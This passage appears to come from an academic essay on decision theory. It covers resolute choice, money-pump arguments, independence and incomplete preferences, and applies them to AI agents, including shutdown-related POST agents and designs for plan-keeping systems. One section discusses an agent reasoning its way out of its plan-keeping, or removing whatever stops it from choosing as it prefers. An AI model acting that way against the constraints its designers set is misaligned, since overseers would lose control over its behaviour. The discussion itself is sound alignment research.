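Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends the same behaviour differently. When the agent reaches the last offer, she has already run a one-in-three risk of ending up with nothing. Separability requires her to ignore that risk because it is over. Machina replies, in a passage Lotito quotes, that such a risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", and that this doesn't make it irrelevant.

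At the last offer, his agent evaluates each option as part of the whole lottery she faced at the start, including the branch on which she would have got nothing. She therefore compares "B if E", worth 0.58, with "A if E", worth 0.50, and keeps B. A separable agent at the same point would compare only A and B, and take A.

Lotito considers the two models substantially equivalent, and in this tree they do lead to the same choice, but the agents make it for different reasons. McClennen's agent keeps B because of her plan, and would take A if she had none. Machina's agent prefers B at that point, given the risk she has run, so she never has to choose against her preferences. Machina's approach is also narrower. The coffee drinker with cyclic preferences faces no chance events, so when she is offered C for A, she has no past risk to take into account and only a plan can stop her from accepting.

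An agent of Machina's kind must keep some record of the risks it has run. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows one way to build history into preferences, using a standard reinforcement learning model of step-by-step choice. The agent ranks pairs, each consisting of a plan and a variable that changes with what the agent consumes and which state of the world follows. Dynamic consistency then applies to these pairs. If the agent would like one plan's continuation at least as much as another's in every state that might come next, it must already like the first plan at least as much as the second.

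In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one. The coin comes up for Abigail. If the mother ignored the past, she would now want to toss the coin again, since she still prefers tossing to picking. Instead, she gives the treat to Abigail, which seems reasonable.

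Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes. Once we describe them fully, she can ignore the rest of the tree and still behave as she does. This seems right about the mother. But Machina needs past risk to matter without being part of any outcome, and the mother's case doesn't show that it can. If the agent with the die cares about her past risk as the mother cares about fairness, that risk belongs in the description of her outcomes, and she may not violate independence at all. If she doesn't, the example gives her no reason to turn down A.

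### What resolute choice guarantees

An agent that keeps to its plans, for whatever reason, has protection against dominated plans that doesn't depend on independence, and three premises are enough to show this. Jaffray describes the problem as ensuring that an agent selects a nondominated strategy after giving up separability.

- **Ranking.** The agent's ranking of its plans has no cycles, and it puts every dominated plan below the plan that dominates it.
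- **Knowledge.** The agent knows the tree, and the tree is finite.
- **Execution.** The agent carries out a top-ranked plan, meaning one that it ranks below no other available plan.

If all three hold, the agent never carries out a dominated plan.

The proof first shows that there is a top-ranked plan, meaning one that the agent ranks below no other. If we start with any plan and keep moving to one the agent ranks higher, we never return to an earlier plan, because the ranking has no cycles. Since there are only finitely many plans, we must eventually reach a top-ranked one. The proof then shows that no other plan dominates the top-ranked plan the agent carries out. If one did, the agent would rank it higher, by the ranking premise, and the plan it carried out would not be top-ranked.

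The strength of this guarantee depends on what "dominated" means. If a dominated plan is just one that the agent ranks below another, the second half of the ranking premise is true by definition, and the result is only that the agent gets what it ranked highest. The result is more informative if "dominated" means worse in every state of the world. In that case, whatever happens, the agent never pays the fee for a lottery it could have had without it. It can still be unlucky, since an agent that follows Keep gets nothing if E does not occur.

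The proof doesn't use independence, completeness or continuity, and the only part of transitivity it needs is the absence of cycles. In the tree with the die, all three agents satisfy the ranking and knowledge premises, but only the resolute agent carries out the top-ranked plan. The naive agent abandons it halfway, and the sophisticated agent never starts it.

The tree has to be finite because an infinite tree may have no top-ranked plan, even for an agent that maximises expected utility. Gustafsson describes a trader who offers more and more money in an endless series of trades. The agent can stop after any trade and keep what it has gained, but if it accepts every offer, it must return everything and pay a fee. Stopping one trade later is always better, so no plan is best. Real agents face finite trees, but these can be so large that the best plan is hard to find.

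### Which rankings pass

The rank-dependent agents in the example satisfy the ranking premise. Their rule gives every lottery a number, so their preferences can't form a cycle. It also ranks a lottery below any other that beats it in every state. Suppose X gives at least ε more utility than Y in every state, where ε > 0. Adding ε to every outcome of Y raises its value by ε, because the rule starts from the worst outcome at full weight and the steps between outcomes stay the same. This is also why the fee of 0.03 lowered the value of "B if E" by exactly 0.03. X is at least as good as the improved Y in every state, so its chance of reaching any given level of utility is at least as high. Since the weighting function w never decreases, X is also worth at least as much, so V(X) ≥ V(Y) + ε > V(Y).

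If w is flat anywhere, an agent may choose a lottery that is worse in some states and equal in the others. An agent with w(p) = 0 for every probability below 1 cares only about the worst possible outcome, so it is indifferent between an even chance of $3 million and an even chance of $1 million if both pay nothing otherwise. It might therefore carry out a plan that leads to the smaller prize. The agent in the report's example doesn't have this problem, because its weighting function, w(p) = p/(2 − p), rises everywhere.

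Another rule for distorting probabilities violates the ranking premise outright. It weights the probability of each outcome separately, rather than the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, and values a lottery at Σ w(p(o))·u(o). Suppose an agent uses this rule with the same w to compare $1 million for certain, which has utility 1, with an even chance of two larger prizes, which have utilities 1.1 and 1.2.

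| Rule | $1 million for certain | Even chance of the larger prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-dependent | 1 | 1.1 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 1.133 |
| Each outcome weighted separately | 1 | 1/3 × 1.1 + 1/3 × 1.2 = 0.767 |

The second rule ranks the certain $1 million first, although the gamble pays more however the coin lands. This happens because w(1/2) = 1/3, so the weights of the two equally likely outcomes add up to only 2/3. An agent with this rule will take a dominated option even in a tree with just one choice, and resoluteness can't prevent it, because the agent ranks a dominated plan highest.

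However, the two rules agree on A, B, "A if E" and "B if E", since each has only one outcome with a utility above zero. Someone who saw an agent choose only among those four lotteries couldn't tell which rule it was using. To find out whether the guarantee applies, one has to test the agent on lotteries with several different prizes.

### Plans for an agent with cyclic preferences

The coffee drinker doesn't satisfy the other half of the ranking premise. Her preferences form a cycle, so for every plan there is another whose result she prefers. She has no top-ranked plan to carry out, and being resolute doesn't help until she has another way to pick a plan.

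She can use the rule that the naive drinker followed earlier, which Gustafsson calls the Uncovered-Choice Rule and takes from Thomas Schwartz. Option X *covers* option Y if she prefers X to Y and also to everything she prefers Y to. She may choose any option that no other option covers. As before, the rule excludes only A−. She can therefore plan to end with A, B or C without paying, and a resolute drinker will carry out that plan.

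The earlier proof works for her too if we replace "ranks above" with "covers". If one option covers a second and the second covers a third, then the first also covers the third. Since nothing covers itself, covering can't form a cycle, even when her preferences do. A finite tree therefore always contains at least one uncovered plan. A plan that is soured in every state is always covered, provided that she prefers the unsoured plan to the soured one and to everything she prefers the soured one to.

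The choice of rule matters because, as Gustafsson points out, a different rule that Schwartz had proposed earlier permits A−. Schwartz's rule allows any member of the smallest groups of options such that nothing outside a group beats anything inside it. The drinker prefers A− to B, B to C, C to A and A to A−, so all four options form one cycle and belong to the same group. If she followed this rule, she could resolutely carry out a plan to pay the fee.

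Arif Ahmed has proposed a defence that requires less of her. On his principle of self-regulation, as Gustafsson describes it, she should avoid, where she can, any step that might lead through permissible choices to an outcome she wouldn't have picked from the full list. She therefore refuses to pay the opening fee, but she doesn't have to follow a plan after that. If we accept the principle, it protects her in the tree where the fee comes first, but not in every tree. Suppose she must first pick one of three pairs (A− or B, B− or C, C− or A) and then one option from that pair. She prefers the soured option in each pair, so whichever pair she picks, she ends up with something that was available unsoured in another pair.

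Gustafsson doesn't consider this a true money pump, because the trader may have to hand over a better cup than the one she started with. The case still shows what a plan adds to self-regulation, since a resolute drinker can pick the third pair, take A, and leave C−.

The coffee drinker's protection is still weaker than that of the agent with the die, who carries out the plan she ranked highest. Whichever plan the coffee drinker carries out, she preferred another from the start. If she plans to keep A in the tree where the fee comes first, she prefers the plan leading to C even as she adopts her own.

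## Is it rational to keep a plan one would now rather drop?

A plan protects the coffee drinker or the agent with the die only if she carries it out, which means passing up something she would otherwise choose. If E occurs, the plan requires the agent with the die to keep B, which is worth 0.967 to her, although she is free to take A, which is worth 1. Gustafsson argues that nobody has explained how she could rationally keep B and still have the preferences that resolute choice was meant to defend. He finds six explanations in the literature and rejects them all.

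McClennen gave at least three different accounts of what the agent wants at the last offer. Gustafsson cites McClennen's work from 1985 and 1990 for the idea that adopting a plan changes what the agent later prefers, work from 1997 for the idea that she has a second-order preference for being steadfast, and work from 2009 for the idea that she cares how she reached an outcome. An objection to one account may not apply to the others.

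### Choosing against a preference

The simplest explanation is that she prefers A but keeps B because she planned to. Gustafsson attributes this view to the philosophers David Gauthier and Lara Buchak. He replies that it is irrational to choose against the preference one has when choosing, because the description of each outcome already includes everything she cares about. If she still prefers A after taking all of that into account, she has no reason to keep B.

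Gauthier argues that the agent should compare keeping the plan with never having adopted it. By that comparison, she does better to keep B, as she did in McClennen's test of mutual benefit, because without the plan she would have paid the fee. Gustafsson, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, answers that this comparison was relevant when she was deciding whether to adopt the plan. At the last offer, her alternative to B is A, which she prefers.

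Gauthier's comparison is also ambiguous in the tree without the opening offer. Keeping the plan looks better if the agent compares B with the lottery "A if E", which she would have held before the roll, but worse if she compares B with A, which she would be holding now. The comparison with A seems fairer, because both sides reflect the result of the roll. If so, Gauthier's defence fails in this tree, as McClennen's test did.

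McClennen (1993) gives a better reply in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*. He agrees that agents should choose by their preferences among outcomes. But when an agent's preferences at the time of planning conflict with her preferences at the time of choice, this principle alone doesn't determine which she should follow. The later ones take priority only if we add separability. McClennen calls an agent who accepts separability an incremental reasoner. She reconsiders the plan at every step, even when she has learned nothing the plan didn't allow for.

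The agent with the die has both of her conflicting preferences from the start. Gustafsson holds that her preference for A should guide her choice at the last offer, because only A and B are still available. McClennen can fairly reply that this assumes separability, which is the condition in dispute. But that reply only leaves the question open, because the agent still needs a reason to be guided by "B if E" once E has occurred and she can no longer hold that lottery.

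### Changing the preference or removing the choice

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz reads McClennen's 1990 book as saying that commitment to a plan changes the agent's preferences. Suppose that someone with cyclic preferences plans to trade twice and turn down the third trade. At the outset, she prefers the third trade to keeping what she plans to hold. After two trades, her commitment to the plan has reversed that preference, so the third trade no longer tempts her.

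Gustafsson objects that if agents have to replace their preferences to escape exploitation, the original preferences still look irrational, so the money-pump argument succeeds even though the pump itself fails. The strength of this objection depends on how much the agent's preferences change. If the agent with the die comes to prefer B to A permanently, she no longer violates independence in this case, and she has conceded Gustafsson's point. But she might prefer B only while the plan is in force. She would then still choose A over B if a stranger offered her both the next day, and she would rank her plans in the next decision tree as she did in this one. She would still violate independence, except in choices that a plan covers.

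He also objects that adopting a plan in this way is an extra option, which the tree should show as a separate branch at the start. We can then attach a penalty to that branch. If the penalty for changing her preferences is more than 0.03, the plan is worth less than 0.55 to the agent with the die, and she goes back to paying the fee. Rabinowicz rejects a similar complaint about resolute choice in general. It would be justified if choosing a plan and following it were a single decision, but "a resolute agent is not a robot". She decides again at each step and could deviate at any of them, so the tree stays the same.

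Another of the six explanations is that the agent loses the ability to deviate from its plan. His reply doesn't help such an agent. Gustafsson finds this explanation implausible for people, who can obviously still abandon a plan after adopting it. It also changes the problem, because the agent in the original tree can choose between A and B. Homer's Odysseus could be tied to the mast or sail past the Sirens untied, and a tree that describes his situation must include both options.

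McClennen doesn't defend this explanation. In the 1993 article he considers an agent who hires someone to carry out irrevocable written instructions, and he classes this as precommitment, a form of sophisticated choice. Precommitment is only second best, since it uses up resources and flexibility. In the tree with the die, a clerk who charged less than 0.03 would be a better deal than the trader, but the agent would still be paying to carry out a plan that a resolute agent carries out for free.

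### Caring about the plan itself

On the second-order explanation, the agent still prefers A to B but keeps B because she has a higher-level preference for sticking to her plans. Gustafsson replies that the axioms apply to her preferences all things considered, which already include whatever she cares about at the higher level.

McClennen also probably did not mean this view to rest on a simple liking for steadfastness. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, in a footnote on the page Gustafsson cites, McClennen describes a person who just happens to value consistency with earlier choices, and sets that case aside. Not everyone has this taste, and someone who does maximises utility in the ordinary way by indulging it. McClennen wanted a reason for keeping to plans that applies to people without it.

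The more promising version counts whether she kept her plan as part of the outcome. At the last offer she then chooses between "B, having kept to my plan" and "A, having dropped it", and she can prefer the first even if she prefers A to B in general. For that, with her numbers, dropping the plan has to bother her by more than 0.033, the difference between A and B. Gustafsson finds this approach in Machina's 1989 article and McClennen's 2009 work.

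If we allow outcomes like these, the money-pump trees may not be possible, because each outcome now includes facts about the tree it belongs to. Gustafsson therefore has to argue about what it is rational to care about. He holds that having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it, and that whatever reasons the coffee drinker had for adopting hers no longer matter. He adds that she preferred ending with C to ending with A even when she adopted the plan to keep A, so nothing she ever wanted, apart from the plan itself, supports turning down C.

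That last step doesn't apply to the agent with the die. When she adopted her plan, she wanted to keep B if E occurred, since she ranked "B if E" above "A if E". The coffee drinker's plan, by contrast, went against a preference about the very choice it required. Gustafsson can still say that the die agent's earlier preference is no longer relevant, but he needs a reason that doesn't just restate separability. So his case here is stronger against cyclic preferences than against preferences that violate independence.

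*McClennen on Resolute Choice* defends keeping plans in another way. Phoebe resolves to drive her sick friend Timothy to the hospital. When the time comes, she would rather pay a limousine service, which would be less of a burden to her overall, though she has learned nothing new. On this view, following through keeps her a single coherent self over time, which gives her a reason to do it even when it doesn't maximise her utility. Gustafsson would presumably ask why coherence should mean acting on what she resolved rather than on what she now prefers. And if we counted coherence as part of her outcomes, an agent like Phoebe wouldn't be a counterexample to expected utility theory.

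Every version of this approach has the same problem as Machina's example of the mother. Gustafsson cites John Broome's argument that we need limits on what people can rationally care about, because otherwise any behaviour could satisfy the axioms under some description of the outcomes. A defender who rejects all such limits can defend the agent's conduct as rational, but perhaps not the claim that rational agents may violate independence.

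McClennen also suggested in 2009 that agents might have an overriding preference against being money-pumped. Gustafsson compares this to honouring sunk costs, since it is unclear why an agent who can no longer have something for free should care that she once could have.

For the agent with the die, such a preference has a worse defect, because it makes her refuse the opening fee but doesn't make her keep B. Once she has refused, nobody is trying to charge her anything, and taking A doesn't count as being pumped, so she takes A if E occurs. She avoids exploitation but ends up with the lottery "A if E", worth 0.50, when paying the fee would have given her 0.55.

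### Plans as tie-breakers, and resoluteness as a skill

Under a weaker rule, which Gustafsson finds in Rabinowicz's 1995 work, an agent follows her plan unless she prefers not to. This rule doesn't help at the last offer, because the agent with the die prefers A, but it can help an agent with preferential gaps. For example, suppose an agent plans to keep her apple and so turns down a free orange. She then has to choose between keeping the apple and swapping it for an orange at a cost of a dime. She has no preference between these, so under the rule she keeps the apple. Without the rule, she might pay a dime for an orange she could have had for free.

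Gustafsson objects that it would not be irrational for her to take the orange less a dime at that point. She ruled it out at the start only because she could have had the orange without losing the dime, and that is no longer possible. The objection works only if the rule is meant to be a requirement of rationality. But as Gustafsson notes, Rabinowicz stresses that an agent can rationally expect to follow it. Someone with no preference either way can let her plan decide without giving up anything she prefers.

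Rabinowicz takes a similar view of resoluteness in general. He treats it as a form of self-control. People have it to different degrees, can improve it by training, and tend to manage it better over short periods than long. Resoluteness is desirable, but rationality doesn't require it. Whether a decision is rational depends on what the agent believes and values when she makes it.

He compares a person over time to a married couple with joint property. The wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, while the husband prefers Z to Y. A trader can sell Y to the wife for X, Z to the husband for Y, and then X back to the wife for Z, charging a fee each time. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences, and neither makes an irrational trade. They would do better if they coordinated, but we wouldn't call either of them irrational for failing to.

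Rabinowicz therefore recommends what he calls wise choice. The agent considers only plans she expects she would carry out if she adopted them, and picks the best. The agent with the die refuses to pay the fee if she is confident that she would keep B, and otherwise pays it. Unlike Gustafsson, Rabinowicz doesn't take her vulnerability to the trader as proof that her preferences are irrational, and unlike McClennen, he doesn't think she has to be resolute.

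### The dispute over *On The Independence Axiom*

A recent exchange in the AI alignment community covered many of the same points. Kendiukhov's essay *On The Independence Axiom*, published on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians spent centuries trying to prove before they found consistent geometries without it. Kendiukhov points out that an agent could keep dynamic consistency, give up separability, and still be safe from money pumps.

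Kendiukhov's main example comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with Ole Peters that ranks gambles by how fast an agent's wealth grows over time, rather than by an average over possible outcomes. Suppose each round of a game multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. On average, a round leaves you with 5% more. But one win and one loss together multiply your wealth by 0.9, so if you keep betting everything you own, you will almost certainly be ruined. He claims that an agent who maximises long-run growth is a natural resolute chooser, because it evaluates the whole sequence of bets and then carries out its strategy.

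In a comment on the essay, Thornley objected that it doesn't deal with Gustafsson's arguments, which he summarised as a dilemma. A resolute agent must either act against her preferences when the time comes or change them, and changing them doesn't defend the ones she started with. Kendiukhov replied that the growth maximiser does neither, because it cares about the whole trajectory at every point. It seems to act against its preferences only if we assume that its real preferences are about the rest of the trajectory.

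Kendiukhov's reply is close to Machina's position and has the same weakness. The agent with the die would take A if a stranger offered her the choice, so she prefers A to B when nothing came before. Kendiukhov needs a reason why that preference should give way at the last offer. He says that rejecting independence just means rejecting the assumption behind Gustafsson's dilemma, but then his reply can't persuade anyone who hasn't already rejected independence.

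Another commenter accepted that an agent can drop separability without being pumped, but denied that Kendiukhov had shown why it should. The commenter argued that agents that satisfy independence also stick to their plans, so to support resolute choice Kendiukhov would need a case in which the growth maximiser keeps to a plan that it would abandon if it considered only what was still ahead. The objection is correct about the standard case, in which wealth compounds. Maximising growth is then the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, as Kendiukhov agrees. That is an expected-utility rule, so the agent never wants to abandon its plan.

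Kendiukhov's better example is an agent whose attitude to a gamble depends on the whole process the gamble belongs to. The agent judges gambles by the logarithm of its wealth if wealth compounds, and by the amount of money if gains add up, so changing one branch of a lottery can reverse its ranking of the others. This does violate independence, but it also brings back the original difficulty. When the agent learns that one branch won't happen, it can either apply its rule to what remains, which may mean dropping the plan, or keep counting a branch that is now impossible.

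The same commenter argued that giving up separability means forgoing money, which is exactly what people dislike about money pumps, so we need a reason to treat one as a disaster and the other as acceptable. The reason, at least for the agent with the die, is that paying the fee leaves her worse off in every state, while turning down A is a loss only given her attitude to risk.

The agent's plan never requires her to turn down an option that is better in every remaining state. If it did, she would have ranked above it a plan that differed only in that choice, and would have adopted that plan instead.

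### Does it matter for a machine?

Thornley's 2025 paper on shutdown is more relaxed about resolute choice than his comment might suggest. It considers the worry that an agent with preferential gaps will notice that traders could exploit it, and will fill the gaps in advance to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can keep its gaps and protect itself by making plans and sticking to them. Some philosophers argue that this is irrational, because an agent's preference between two options shouldn't depend on the past. Thornley doesn't try to refute them. He says that it only matters to someone building agents whether resolute choice is possible, and that it clearly is.

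This is consistent with his criticism of Kendiukhov, who defended resolute choice as rational. It is also a good answer to anyone who thinks Gustafsson's arguments show such agents can't exist. An engineer can use an irrational procedure if it reliably does what she wants. But several quite different kinds of machine could count as resolute choosers, and some of them may no longer have the preferences the engineer was trying to protect.

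Thornley's definition of preference removes part of this problem. He says an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X when offered just the two, and lacks a preference if it would choose randomly between them. By this definition, the agent with the die prefers A to B even if it always keeps B when following a plan. We don't have to decide whether it keeps B against its preference or because its preference has changed, since it acts the same at the last offer either way.

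The inner workings still matter for predicting what the agent will do in new situations. If a system keeps B only because something overrides its estimate that A is better, it will take A whenever the override fails. If adopting a plan really changes the estimate, there is no override to fail, but the change might persist after the plan has ended. Here is one way an engineer might try to build each of the six:

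| Explanation | What she could build | At the last offer | Original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting against preference | A policy trained to take the planned action, however it values the alternatives | Keeps B | Intact in choices outside a plan |
| Revised preferences | A system that rewrites its ranking when it adopts a plan | Keeps B | Intact only if it restores the old ranking afterwards |
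| No ability to deviate | A planner with a separate executor that cannot re-plan | Keeps B | Intact in the planner |
| Second-order preference | A supervising component that overrides the ranking of options | Keeps B | Intact, but overridden |
| Outcomes that include plan-keeping | A penalty for leaving the plan | Keeps B if the penalty exceeds 0.033 | Intact, with one concern added |
| Keeping the plan unless one prefers not to | A tie-breaking rule | **Takes A** | Intact |

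The executor that cannot re-plan is the easiest to understand. It works like the agent McClennen describes hiring to carry out a plan, except that it doesn't have to be paid. This makes it a form of precommitment rather than resolute choice in his sense, and Rabinowicz said that a resolute agent is not a robot of this kind. An engineer needn't care about the label, but she should care about the lost flexibility, because a fixed executor will carry out a plan even if it rests on a mistake.

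McClennen's account of incremental reasoning suggests a remedy. He distinguishes revising a plan because of new information from reconsidering it merely because one has reached the next step. An executor could hand control back to the planner only when something happens that the plan doesn't cover, such as the trader offering a fourth lottery. The die landing on a number from 1 to 4 wouldn't count, because the plan already covers that case. Once back in control, the planner would have to rank its new options together with the risks it has already run. Otherwise it would take A the first time something unplanned happened.

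Rewarding an agent for keeping to its plans is less drastic, but a poorly designed reward can make the agent exploitable. Suppose the agent with the die gets a bonus of 0.04 every time it makes a choice as planned, which is enough to make it keep B. It now has a reason to seek out choices it doesn't need. A trader could charge it 0.02 for the chance to turn down a worthless offer, and it would plan to pay, turn the offer down and collect the bonus. It would gain 0.02 by its new preferences, but by its original ones it would have paid for nothing, which is what the plan was supposed to prevent.

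A penalty for departing from the plan avoids this. An agent that does what it planned never incurs the penalty, so it values its plans as before. If the penalty exceeds 0.033, taking A against the plan is worth less to the agent than keeping B. The penalty has to be larger than any temptation the agent will meet. The engineer also has to define what counts as a plan, or the agent could avoid the penalty by never committing to anything.

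### Could the agent reason its way out?

Thornley is replying to a worry about agents that examine their own preferences and change those that leave them worse off. Such an agent can also examine its habit of keeping to plans. If it came to agree with Gustafsson and acted on its views about rationality, it would take A. So although an engineer doesn't need to know who is right in the philosophical dispute, she may need to know what a capable agent would conclude about it.

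That could depend on when the agent thinks about it. Before the roll, keeping to the plan is worth 0.58 to it, more than anything else it can get. It then has no reason to stop being resolute, or to become an expected-utility maximiser, since that would lead it to make choices in other situations that it now ranks lower. But if it doubts that it will keep to the plan and expects to take A at the last offer, it can no longer get 0.58, and it might prefer to replace its preferences with ones that traders can't exploit. The agent's preferences would therefore tend to stay stable while it trusts itself to keep its plans, but a few lapses could undermine them.

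At the last offer, the agent gains 0.033 by dropping the plan. This is a poor bargain if it expects to meet the trader again, because an agent that has learned not to trust itself will pay 0.03 at the start of every later tree. But then it keeps B for the sake of future gains, which even a separable agent could do. This reason also disappears in the last tree it faces. If it knows which tree is last, it can foresee that it will take A there whatever it does earlier, so keeping B in the tree before that brings no future gain either.

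*Rational Planning Agency* asks whether people who reflect on the norms of planning, including the stability of plans over time, would still accept them. It finds good practical reasons for being a planning agent, but says that more is needed to explain why the norms have force in a particular case. Similarly, the agent at the last offer can agree that keeping to plans has served it well and still ask why it should keep this one. If Rabinowicz is right, rationality permits it to be resolute but doesn't require it, so reflection alone may not settle what it should do.

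Some of the designs in the table seem to withstand this scrutiny better than others. An agent that keeps B while preferring A has a standing reason to remove whatever stops it from choosing A. A planner with a rigid executor has a similar reason once E occurs, if the planner is still running and can access the executor's instructions. An agent that minds leaving its plans does better, because at the last offer it prefers, all things considered, to keep B. Gustafsson would call its concern for plans irrational. But the agent would lose by its own standards if it dropped the plan, so his verdict would move it to do so only if it cared more about that verdict than about its plans.

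## Incomplete preferences and the plans that protect them

Traders can also lead an agent with preferential gaps into dominated plans. But if its preferences are otherwise coherent, this agent, unlike the agent with the die or the coffee drinker, can avoid those plans without ever turning down an option it prefers.

Consider a POST agent that collects coins. Let A be a long run with 10 coins, A− a long run with 9, and B a short run with 5. The agent prefers A to A−, because the two runs have the same length. It has no preference between B and either long run.

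### Losing a coin by chance

The agent starts with A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. If the agent accepts, the trader offers to swap B for A−. Gustafsson calls this decision tree the Single-Souring Money Pump. Suppose the agent is myopic and chooses at random, with equal probability, whenever it has no preference. It accepts the first trade half the time, and then accepts the second half the time, so it ends with A− one time in four. In those cases it has one coin less than if it had kept A.

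In the single-sweetening version, the trader's last offer is A+, a long run with 11 coins. The agent now loses by refusing, because half the time it keeps A when it could have had A+ by accepting both swaps.

The souring tree is a poor way to make money from the agent. The agent's preferences don't require it to make both swaps, and the trader may end up giving B for A, which needn't be a good deal for him. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing. To argue that preferential gaps are irrational, he builds a tree in which the agent pays because it looks ahead.

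### The Precaution Money Pump

The agent again starts with A. Let A−− be a long run with 8 coins and B− a short run with 4.

| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay 1 coin to end the trading | It gets A− | It goes on to offer 2 |
| 2. Pay 2 coins to end the trading | It gets A−− | It goes on to offer 3 |
| 3. Swap A for B | It gets B | It goes on to offer 4 |
| 4. Swap A for B− | It gets B− | It keeps A |

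Ordinary backward induction requires a prediction of what the agent will do later, but a preferential gap between two options doesn't determine which one the agent will choose. Gustafsson therefore uses precautionary backward induction. The agent lists the outcomes that each option might lead to if it makes no irrational choice afterwards. It must not choose X over Y if some possible outcome of X is worse than some possible outcome of Y, and no possible outcome of Y is worse than any possible outcome of X.

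At offer 4 the agent might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to B, so it would accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between A−− and B, and it might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave it with A−−, which is worse than A−, and the only other possible result is B, which it doesn't prefer to A−. So it pays at offer 1 and ends up with A−, although refusing all four offers would have left it with A.

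A myopic agent does better here. It turns down the first two offers because it prefers A, and then tosses its coin. It ends with B half the time, A a quarter of the time and B− a quarter of the time. Only B− is dominated, whereas the cautious agent loses a coin every time.

Gustafsson defends the caution by going back to the souring tree. An agent that makes both swaps ends with A− when it could have kept A, so it has made a mistake. By separability, the mistake can't be the swap of B for A−, because the agent has no preference between those two and A is no longer available, so it must be the swap of A for B. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later. Giving up A for B is therefore irrational even if the agent stops at B.

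This seems too strict for an agent that is certain it would stop at B. Gustafsson replies that certainty doesn't weaken his argument, because he assumes nothing about what the agent believes. But he accepts that the argument would fail if the agent were rationally required to follow a tie-breaking rule that favours B, since separability would then be false. His case against gaps therefore depends on separability, as does his case against the agent with the die.

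The pump is more dangerous to a POST agent than to people with ordinary gaps. Gustafsson has to assume that if a person's gap remains after a small loss on one side, it also remains after some small loss on the other. A POST agent meets that condition by design because, as Thornley explains, no improvement or worsening, however large, gives it a preference between runs of different lengths. The trader can therefore ask for 9 coins at offer 1 and all 10 at offer 2. By the same reasoning, the cautious agent accepts a long run with 1 coin, because refusing might leave it with a long run with none. Gustafsson needs a longer scheme to ruin someone with ordinary gaps. That person must either pay a large sum at the start or face a long series of such trees with gradually smaller payments.

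### The veto rule and the Caprice Rule

One simple defence is to refuse any trade that isn't clearly an improvement. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) discusses an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. No single utility function fits these preferences, because anchovy would need the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, whose utilities must differ.

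A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. For the POST agent, one function could rank every long run above every short one, and another could do the reverse. Both would assign higher values to runs with more coins when the runs are the same length. Under John Wentworth's veto rule, the agent turns down a trade if any of its functions ranks the offered option below what it already holds.

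The veto rule works in the souring tree and in the Precaution Money Pump, where the agent refuses everything and keeps A. It fails in the sweetening tree, where the agent refuses B because one function ranks short runs lower, and so is never offered A+. The agent makes this mistake every time, while a random agent makes it half the time. The rule also requires the agent to already hold something, and as Thornley notes, some choices have no obvious status quo.

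Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such an agent would gain by committing itself in advance to some of these trades, which would lead to trammelling, the process by which it comes to act as if its preferences were complete. Thornley's answer is to change the rule. His Caprice Rule has two parts:

- Don't make a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result that every utility function ranks at least as high and at least one ranks higher.
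- Choose arbitrarily among the sequences that remain.

Because the agent compares whole sequences, the rule stops it from settling for something worse than an option it has already turned down, which is the danger in the souring tree, or worse than an option it could still reach, which is the danger in the sweetening tree.

| Way of choosing | Souring tree | Sweetening tree | Precaution pump |
|---|---|---|---|
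| Myopic, with coin tosses | A ½, B ¼, **A− ¼** | **A ½**, B ¼, A+ ¼ | B ½, A ¼, **B− ¼** |
| Veto rule | A | **A** | A |
| Precautionary backward induction | A | B or A+ | **A−** |
| Caprice Rule | A or B | B or A+ | A or B |

Bold type marks the dominated results.

An agent that refuses any option worse than one it has turned down never has to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it knows the decision tree. Suppose it prefers D to C, but may not take D because it earlier turned down some Y that it prefers to D. By transitivity, it also prefers Y to C, so it may not take C either. The agent therefore never has to take an option because a better one is forbidden. It also never runs out of permitted options, because it looks ahead and enters a branch only if the branch contains something no worse than what it is giving up.

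The coffee drinker can't use this argument, because her preferences aren't transitive. To keep A as planned, she had to turn down C, which she preferred to A. The POST agent only has to turn down A− for B, or B− for A, and it doesn't prefer the option it turns down in either case.

### Why there are no coherence theorems

Thornley argues that no theorem proves that an agent is liable to choose dominated plans unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Writers on AI risk have often appealed to "coherence theorems" that supposedly prove this, but Thornley argues that the theorems people cite prove other things. If there were such a theorem, the Caprice Rule would have to fail in some cases.

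John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences have the expected-utility form if and only if they satisfy the four axioms. Their theorem doesn't show that violating an axiom leaves the agent worse off. Leonard Savage's theorem is the same kind of result, but it also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they apply to agents whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability and don't constrain preferences.

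The complete class theorem comes closest. Roughly, the theorem is that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the possible circumstances. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't be used against an agent with incomplete preferences.

We can also show directly that no such theorem could be true. The earlier proof that a resolute agent never carries out a dominated plan doesn't assume complete preferences, and an agent with incomplete preferences can meet all three of the proof's premises.

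Money-pump arguments remain, but they rest on premises that one can deny, such as separability. The premises of the argument for completeness are especially important, because Gustafsson relies on completeness when he defends transitivity, the full independence axiom and continuity. If gaps in preferences are acceptable, those defences fail. His pump against strict cycles doesn't need completeness, and neither does the pump against the agent with the die.

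### Dynamic Strong Maximality

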